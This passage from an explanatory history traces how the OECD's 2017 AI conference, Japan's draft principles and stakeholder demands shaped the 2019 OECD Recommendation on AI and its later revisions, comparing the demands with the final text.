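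Companies, unions and campaigners could all support this without giving up anything they had argued for. It did not commit anyone to disclosing algorithms, certifying products or changing liability law. Frantz had spoken of a conversation, but by August 2018 the OECD was describing the agreement as support for national and international policy frameworks. That October, two OECD officials, Perset and Nishigata (2018), summarized the key findings of the conference and the 2016 Forum on a slide in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*: AI was transforming the economy and society faster and more deeply than expected, and governments should move fast too.

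## Did the conference lead to the 2018 expert group and the 2019 Recommendation?

By the time Perset and Nishigata showed that slide, a group of experts was already working on AI principles for the OECD. The conference helped bring this about, but it was one stage in a plan the secretariat had announced in 2016. Japan had been asking for a similar text since earlier that year. No provision of the 2019 Recommendation can be shown to come from the conference alone.

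### From Geneva to Osaka

On 20 December 2017, eight weeks after the conference, the OECD and Japan's communications ministry held a workshop with the same title at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva. About 120 people attended, and Wonki Min, the South Korean official who chaired CDEP, moderated. According to the OECD's report of the session, Perset said that the October event was informing the organisation's work, and that the OECD planned to "consider high-level principles for AI". She sounds more tentative in the rough transcript, which wrongly attributes her talk to Microsoft's Carolyn Nguyen. In it, she says that the OECD "might work on" principles once it had done its analysis, as a non-binding framework that could give governments a checklist.

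The workshop's participants were more definite, agreeing that AI needed principles that governments, civil society, companies and researchers would all support. They stressed safety, fairness, privacy, security and inclusiveness, with transparency and accountability underlying them all. All of these except privacy appear in the headings of the five principles that the OECD adopted 17 months later. Nothing on record from Paris is as close to the final text, although the workshop had the same hosts and partly continued the Paris meeting.

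In January 2018 the OECD had a firm plan for a report but not for a standard. A spokesperson told Saez that the organisation would produce an analytical and policy report that year, building on the conference, and that follow-up work "may include" guidelines.

In May 2018, CDEP delegates agreed to form a group to work out what AI principles should cover, with the aim of drafting a Recommendation in 2019. The OECD didn't publish the conference summary until 2 August, so the published version can't have persuaded them, though they may have seen a draft and some had probably attended the conference. The summary's statement that there was "broad agreement" on the need for policy frameworks also appeared after the OECD had decided to write one, which is a reason to give more weight to Frantz's weaker wording from the conference itself.

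According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the expert group met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. The outcome was still open in October 2018, when Perset and Nishigata put a question mark after the words "OECD Council Recommendation on AI" in their slides. They also showed three sets of draft principles: general ones, operational ones for designing and running AI systems, and ones for government policy. The final text has only two parts, one for everyone involved with AI and one for governments.

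CDEP drafted the Recommendation from the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted it on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the 36 member countries signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June, Group of Twenty (G20) leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the Recommendation. Anne Carblanc's 2016 timetable had put a possible draft in 2018, so the plan ran about a year late.

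### The OECD's own account

In the background note, the OECD traces its work on AI to the 2016 Forum and the 2017 conference, followed by research on the technology, its economic effects and national policies. The OECD says that "this work has demonstrated the need" for a stable international policy environment, and that CDEP agreed to draft a Recommendation "against this background". The conference is therefore one of several reasons for the Recommendation, and the note does not rank them. The note's history of the drafting begins with CDEP's decision of May 2018.

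Although the secretariat had an interest in presenting separate activities as steady progress towards a standard, its account fits what officials said beforehand. Carblanc had listed the same steps in the same order in 2016, and Perset connected the conference with possible principles five months before CDEP decided anything.

Some of the Recommendation clearly came from the expert group. *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, the published record of the group's work, highlights in its abstract a common understanding of what an AI system is and a description of the stages in its life, from design to operation. Both subjects had their own subgroups and appear in the Recommendation as definitions. Attendees' accounts of the conference do not mention any attempt to agree on definitions.

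The 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* is a more direct successor to the conference. In the foreword, the OECD writes that the book "builds on" the conference, the expert group's discussions and the Recommendation, which matches the plan the spokesperson had described. The policy chapter follows the Recommendation's headings. Five of its 107 references are to the conference: the summary and the talks by Borges, Ingels, Freeman and Neppel. Three of the four talks deal with liability, so the chapter uses the conference most on a subject that the Recommendation leaves out. The word "liability" does not occur in the 2019 Recommendation.

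### Speakers who joined the expert group

The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Of these, 33 came from national delegations and the European Commission, nine came from the four stakeholder committees, and 13 were invited experts. Four members had certainly spoken in Paris: Marc Rotenberg, Konstantinos Karachalios, Anna Byhovskaya and Christina Colclough. A fifth, Alex Cooke of Australia's industry department, was probably the Cooke who had presented Digital Earth Australia. A separate list of contributors includes a "Doug Franz", with no employer given, who is almost certainly Douglas Frantz.

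Four or five out of 55 is a small share, but the overlap is concentrated in the stakeholder committees other than business. Those committees had five members in the group, four of whom had spoken at the conference. People who had made demands in October 2017 could therefore repeat them while the group was working on the principles.

This doesn't show that they got their seats because of the conference. Delegations nominated experts and the secretariat invited others, according to Perset and Nishigata's slides. The committees would probably have sent the same people without a conference, since Rotenberg, for example, had lobbied the OECD on algorithms since 2014. Finding conference speakers among the invited experts would be better evidence, because the secretariat could choose them freely, but none of the 13 is a known speaker. Joanna Bryson, Frank Levy and Stuart Elliott are not on the list.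 But the surviving accounts identify fewer than half of the conference's speakers, so the real overlap may be larger.

The Geneva workshop had only seven speakers but a comparable overlap with the group. Min became the group's chair, Nguyen joined as one of the business members, and Karen McCabe of IEEE contributed to its work. Garry Kasparov endorsed the group with the words "A good move by the OECD", which appear on one of the October 2018 slides. The slide dates the remark to 4 September 2017, a year before the group first met, so the year is presumably a mistake for 2018.

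### What became of the October 2017 demands

The table compares the main demands with the original 2019 text. CSISAC's report is the source for ITAC's position and for what Byhovskaya said on behalf of the unions.

| Demand in October 2017 | Recommendation of May 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general framework like the Privacy Guidelines (CSISAC) | Five principles and five recommendations to governments, in a non-binding Council standard | Taken up |
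| Algorithmic transparency (CSISAC) | Information that lets people understand an outcome and, if it harms them, challenge it | Softened |
| Human control of AI (TUAC) | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | Softened |
| "Just transition" for workers (TUAC) | "Fair transition", through social dialogue, training and support for displaced workers | Mostly taken up |
| Regulatory parameters (TUAC) | Governments should review and adapt their rules "as appropriate" | Softened |
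| Attention to market concentration and data ownership (TUAC) | General support for competition and for data trusts | Mostly left out |
| Standards and certification for algorithms (ITAC) | Global technical standards, but no certification | Half taken up |
| Safety rules suited to products that keep learning (several speakers) | Safety throughout a system's life, with continuous risk management | Taken up |
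| Answers on liability (several speakers) | No provision | Left out |

Rotenberg got the framework he had asked for, but only part of the transparency. The transparency principle is close to a right to an explanation, since it says that people harmed by a decision should receive plain information about the factors and logic behind it. But companies do not have to publish their code or data processes, and they have to provide only what is "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". A company can therefore use a kind of network that nobody yet knows how to explain and still meet the standard.

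The part of the Recommendation addressed to governments reflects the unions' requests most closely. In their November 2017 briefing, the unions had asked for a fair sharing of productivity gains, and under the Recommendation governments should aim to ensure that AI's benefits are "broadly and fairly shared". The text also includes internationally recognised labour rights and the principle that people should know when they are dealing with AI, "including in the workplace". It does not address regional decline, another of the unions' concerns, and it contains no measure against companies that dominate a market beyond a general encouragement of competition.

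Companies had reason to be satisfied too. The preamble refers to preserving "economic incentives to innovate". The Recommendation advises governments to consider letting developers test systems in controlled conditions and to pay special attention to small firms. It contains nothing specific to artificial general intelligence, which suited the speakers who had warned against making policy for science fiction.

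Under the Recommendation, the manufacturer of the robot mower that injures a child would be expected to keep managing the risks after the sale. That is useful advice, but the Recommendation does not cover who has to pay the child's parents. This is partly because governments can agree that AI should be safe without changing their laws, whereas a rule on compensation would have to fit dozens of national legal systems.

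Most of the demands left some trace, but many were common in 2017. Similar wording is weak evidence of the conference's influence when other texts, most importantly Japan's draft, had used it first.

### Japan's nine principles and other influences

Masahiko Tominaga, a vice-minister at the Japanese communications ministry, presented his country's draft guidelines at the Geneva workshop. They contained nine principles for AI researchers and developers: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Eight of these came from the Takamatsu paper of 2016. The ninth, collaboration, was that developers should pay attention to how AI systems connect with one another.

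Seven of Japan's nine draft principles have a counterpart in the Recommendation. Transparency, safety, security and accountability are in the headings. Privacy is in the text of the second principle, as are the dignity and autonomy that Japan had proposed to protect in 2016. Controllability appears in a weaker form, as "human determination". Only collaboration and user assistance have no clear equivalent. Japan also wanted its guidelines to be human-centred, non-binding and open to constant review, and the Recommendation has all three features. A reader of the Japanese draft could have predicted most of the 2019 principles without knowing what was said at the Paris conference.

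Nobody could have predicted the rest of the Recommendation from Japan's nine principles. They concern what developers should do, whereas half of the Recommendation concerns what governments should do about research funding, data, regulation, skills and jobs. The headings of Japan's list also omit inequality, the natural environment and non-discrimination, although the ministry's study had identified biased decisions as a risk. The conference had discussed several of these subjects at length. Perset told the Geneva workshop that the conference differed from others because it brought together labour ministries, data protection and consumer authorities, and science and space agencies.

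This is the best argument for the conference's influence on the content, but one would expect a Recommendation this broad from the OECD even without the conference. Growth, employment and education are the OECD's usual business, and the 2016 Forum had already discussed jobs and the distribution of gains. The unions had asked for a "just transition" in February 2017, eight months before the conference, and two of their representatives later sat on the expert group.

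The vocabulary of human-centred AI also has several possible sources. Nguyen told the Geneva workshop that the conference had agreed on the need for human-centred AI that "amplifies human ingenuity" and earns people's trust. The Recommendation refers to "augmenting human capabilities" and to "trustworthy AI". However, the G7 ministers had used "human-centric" a month before the conference, and Nguyen also described Microsoft's own use of AI as amplifying human ingenuity. She may have put her company's phrase into her account of what others had agreed. The Future of Life Institute and IEEE had also published principles or recommendations by then, so drafters in 2018 had plenty of similar language to choose from.

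Japan was also involved at several stages. Yuki Yokomori, a Japanese communications ministry official seconded to the OECD, co-proposed the Geneva workshop, according to the OECD's entry in the programme. Susumu Hirano, who had presented the eight principles at the 2016 Forum, was one of Japan's two members in the expert group, and another ministry official contributed to its work. Japan then hosted the Osaka summit, where the G20 leaders welcomed their version of the principles. South Korea, which chaired both CDEP and the expert group, had three members in the group.

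Japan's campaign explains better than the conference does why the OECD took up AI principles. The conference better explains why the proposal met so little resistance. Unions, campaigners and engineers had all used it to ask the OECD for standards or a framework, and CSISAC afterwards urged civil society groups to help prepare CDEP's next meetings. When delegates agreed to a multi-stakeholder expert group in May 2018, they had good reason to expect these groups to take part.

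### Revisions and standing in 2026

In July 2019, CDEP agreed to create a standing network of AI experts because the 2018 expert group had worked well, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). In 2022 the committee set up a permanent working party on AI governance, which has the same acronym as the 2018 group, AIGO.

The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. The first revision, on 8 November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives", the design that researchers in Paris had criticised. In the OECD's current text, the objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and a system infers from its input how to produce its output. The definition now also covers systems that generate content and notes that some systems adapt after deployment. The OECD said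 it aimed for technical accuracy, particularly for generative AI, so the researchers' criticism probably did not cause the change.

The second revision, on 3 May 2024, was broader. It added misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and called on governments to make their AI rules work together across borders. Several changes went back to subjects from 2017:

- People should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is much closer to Japan's "controllability", and to the human control the unions wanted, than the 2019 wording was.
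- Support for displaced workers now explicitly includes social protection.
- Intellectual property, which ITAC had raised in Paris, moved from a mention in the preamble into the list of risks that companies should manage.
- Explanations should now cover the sources of a system's data as well as its logic, but only "where feasible and useful".

The last change gave transparency campaigners more information in principle, but it also gave companies a new reason to withhold it. The revised text still doesn't mention liability.

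The Recommendation remains non-binding in 2026. The number of adhering governments has grown slowly, from 42 at adoption to 46 by July 2021, according to *AI Watch*, a regulatory tracker run by the law firm White & Case. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48. The OECD's *AI principles* page gives no total and refers only to OECD members and "a number of partners worldwide".

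The figure of 46 countries from February 2026 is the membership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which OECD governments and others run jointly to put the principles into practice. CDEP's successor, the Digital Policy Committee, must report to the Council on the Recommendation again by May 2029.
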